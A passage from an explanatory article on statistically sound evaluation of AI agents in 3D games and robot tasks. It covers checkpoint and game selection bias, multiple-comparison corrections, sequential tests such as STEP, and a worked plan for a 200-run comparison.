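The Minecraft comparison of scripted and human demonstrations has the same weakness. The script-trained policy's lead of 18.3 points on held-out tasks was measured at the fifth epoch, but the human-trained policy did best at the third. If each policy is scored at its best epoch, the lead falls to 12.9 points. Liu and colleagues published results for all five epochs, so readers can check this.

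Picking each policy's best checkpoint by its test score isn't a fair solution, though, because it inflates scores in the same way as reporting the best of five runs. Agarwal and colleagues found two instructive cases:

- The developers of an algorithm called CURL reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal's team scored an older algorithm, DER, in the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.
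- The developers of SUNRISE tried eight settings and kept the best one for each game. Agarwal's team imitated this for DER with a setting that had no effect at all, and this explained much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement.

Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint on separate games and then testing only that one.

### Choosing the games and comparing many agents

Games can be selected in the same way. Two agents could be equally good on average, with leads that vary between games as much as SCRIPT2PLAY's lead over GameScaling-9B-S3. If someone tested both on twelve games and reported only the five most favourable to one agent, that agent would appear to lead by about 0.24, close to the 0.28 in the real comparison. Liu and colleagues give a reason for their choice of games that does not depend on the scores, and there is no sign that they selected games in this way. But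 readers can't check when a team chose its games unless the team published its choice before the test.

Comparing many agents makes chance findings more likely. The table of Unreal scores has 15 agents besides SCRIPT2PLAY. If all 16 were equally good and the 15 comparisons with SCRIPT2PLAY were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 54%. This figure is only a guide, because the comparisons all use SCRIPT2PLAY's scores and so are not independent. Comparing every pair of agents would take 120 tests.

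The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A team needs it if a significant result in any one game would be enough for its claim, but not if the claim requires a significant result in every game. Snyder and colleagues wanted to show that one robot policy was better than another on all three of their simulated tasks, so they tested each task at 1% to keep the total error at 3%. Testing each at 3% would have been enough, because if the policy were no better on one of the tasks, they could make the false claim only if that task's test gave a false positive.

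*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a less wasteful method for ranking several policies. Each pair of policies starts with a share of the permitted error. When the evidence settles one comparison, its share passes to the comparisons still open. With three policies and a total permitted error of 6%, for example, each pair might start at 2%. After one decision the other two could use 3% each, and after another the last could use the full 6%. In tests on robot data, the complete method needed up to 50% fewer trials than existing rigorous methods.

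### Stopping when the result is clear

Testers often check results as they come in and stop once one agent is ahead. This invalidates an ordinary significance test, because each check is another chance for a false positive. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten.

Snyder and colleagues built a test called STEP that lets testers check the results after every trial. The testers first set the maximum number of trials and the total error rate. Before the trials begin, STEP spreads the permitted error over them and calculates which combinations of successes justify stopping at each point. For the two towel-folding checkpoints, it would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy instead of 50.

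They also used STEP to compare how the same policy performed under two conditions. A robot cleaning up a spill succeeded in 80% of trials with a familiar towel and mug and 28% with new ones, and STEP needed at most 13 trials per condition to confirm the drop. STEP saved no trials when the difference was small. Another policy succeeded in 68% of trials when distracting objects were rare and 59% when they were more common. The test was still inconclusive after 100 trials in each condition, and the team estimated that it would need a limit of about 500.

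*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores with partial credit, which usually give more information per trial than pass-or-fail results. The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed number of trials.

But these methods reduce the number of runs needed only for claims about the conditions the testers sample. The 50 towel-folding trials for each policy used five starting positions, ten times each, so even a perfect sequential test could support a claim only about those five positions. Similarly, stopping early in tests on five games gives a faster result for those games only. Badithela and colleagues instead assume that every trial uses a randomly drawn task and environment. To use their method for a claim about unseen games, a team would have to draw a new game for each trial.

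### A test with 200 runs

Suppose a team can do 200 runs, 100 for each agent, to test whether its agent plays unseen 3D games better than a rival. The table compares ways to divide these runs among games. It assumes that the lead has a standard deviation of 0.25 between games and 0.24 between pairs of runs in the same game, which are rough estimates from the Unreal results. The last column gives the true average lead that the test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

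| Games | Runs per agent in each game | Margin for the average lead | Detectable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | ±0.32 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 10 | ±0.19 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 4 | ±0.12 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 2 | ±0.09 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1 | ±0.07 | 0.10 |

If runs were the only cost, 100 games would be best. But somebody has to install each game, write its tasks and check the scoring. If preparing a game costs as much as $C$ pairs of runs, the most efficient number of pairs per game is

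$$k = \sqrt{C}\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}}}{\sigma_{\text{games}}},$$

where both standard deviations now refer to the lead. At a cost of 18 pairs, this gives about four. The plan below therefore uses 25 games.

1. Before testing, the team writes down which games its claim covers, for example single-player 3D games with keyboard and mouse controls that came out after the training data ends. Somebody outside the team lists the games that qualify, and a random number generator picks 25 and puts them in order.
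2. The team publishes the list, the tasks, the scoring rules and the main comparison. It chooses its checkpoint on other games and makes no further changes.
3. The team trains both systems twice. Each of the four resulting policies plays two tasks per game, and all of them start a task from the same saved state. This makes 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 runs.
4. For each game, the team calculates one number, the average difference between the two systems. The interval comes from these 25 numbers. Treating the 100 pairs of runs as independent would wrongly shrink the margin from ±0.12 to ±0.07.
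5. If the team wants the option of stopping early, it may test once after 12 games and again after all 25, at the 2.5% level each time.

Two trainings are too few to measure $\sigma_{\text{training}}$, but if one trained version beats the rival and the other loses to it, the team shouldn't claim that its method is better. When the rival is a commercial model that nobody outside the company can retrain, the comparison applies only to the version tested, and the team can use all four runs per game on that version.

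The team should also publish the score for every game, because an average can hide complete failures. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results so that a few extreme scores cannot dominate it. This works well for comparing training algorithms on a fixed benchmark, but it is risky for a claim about unseen games, because an agent that scores 0 in a quarter of the games and 1 in the rest has an interquartile mean of 1. They also suggest plotting the share of results above each possible score, which would show the failures.
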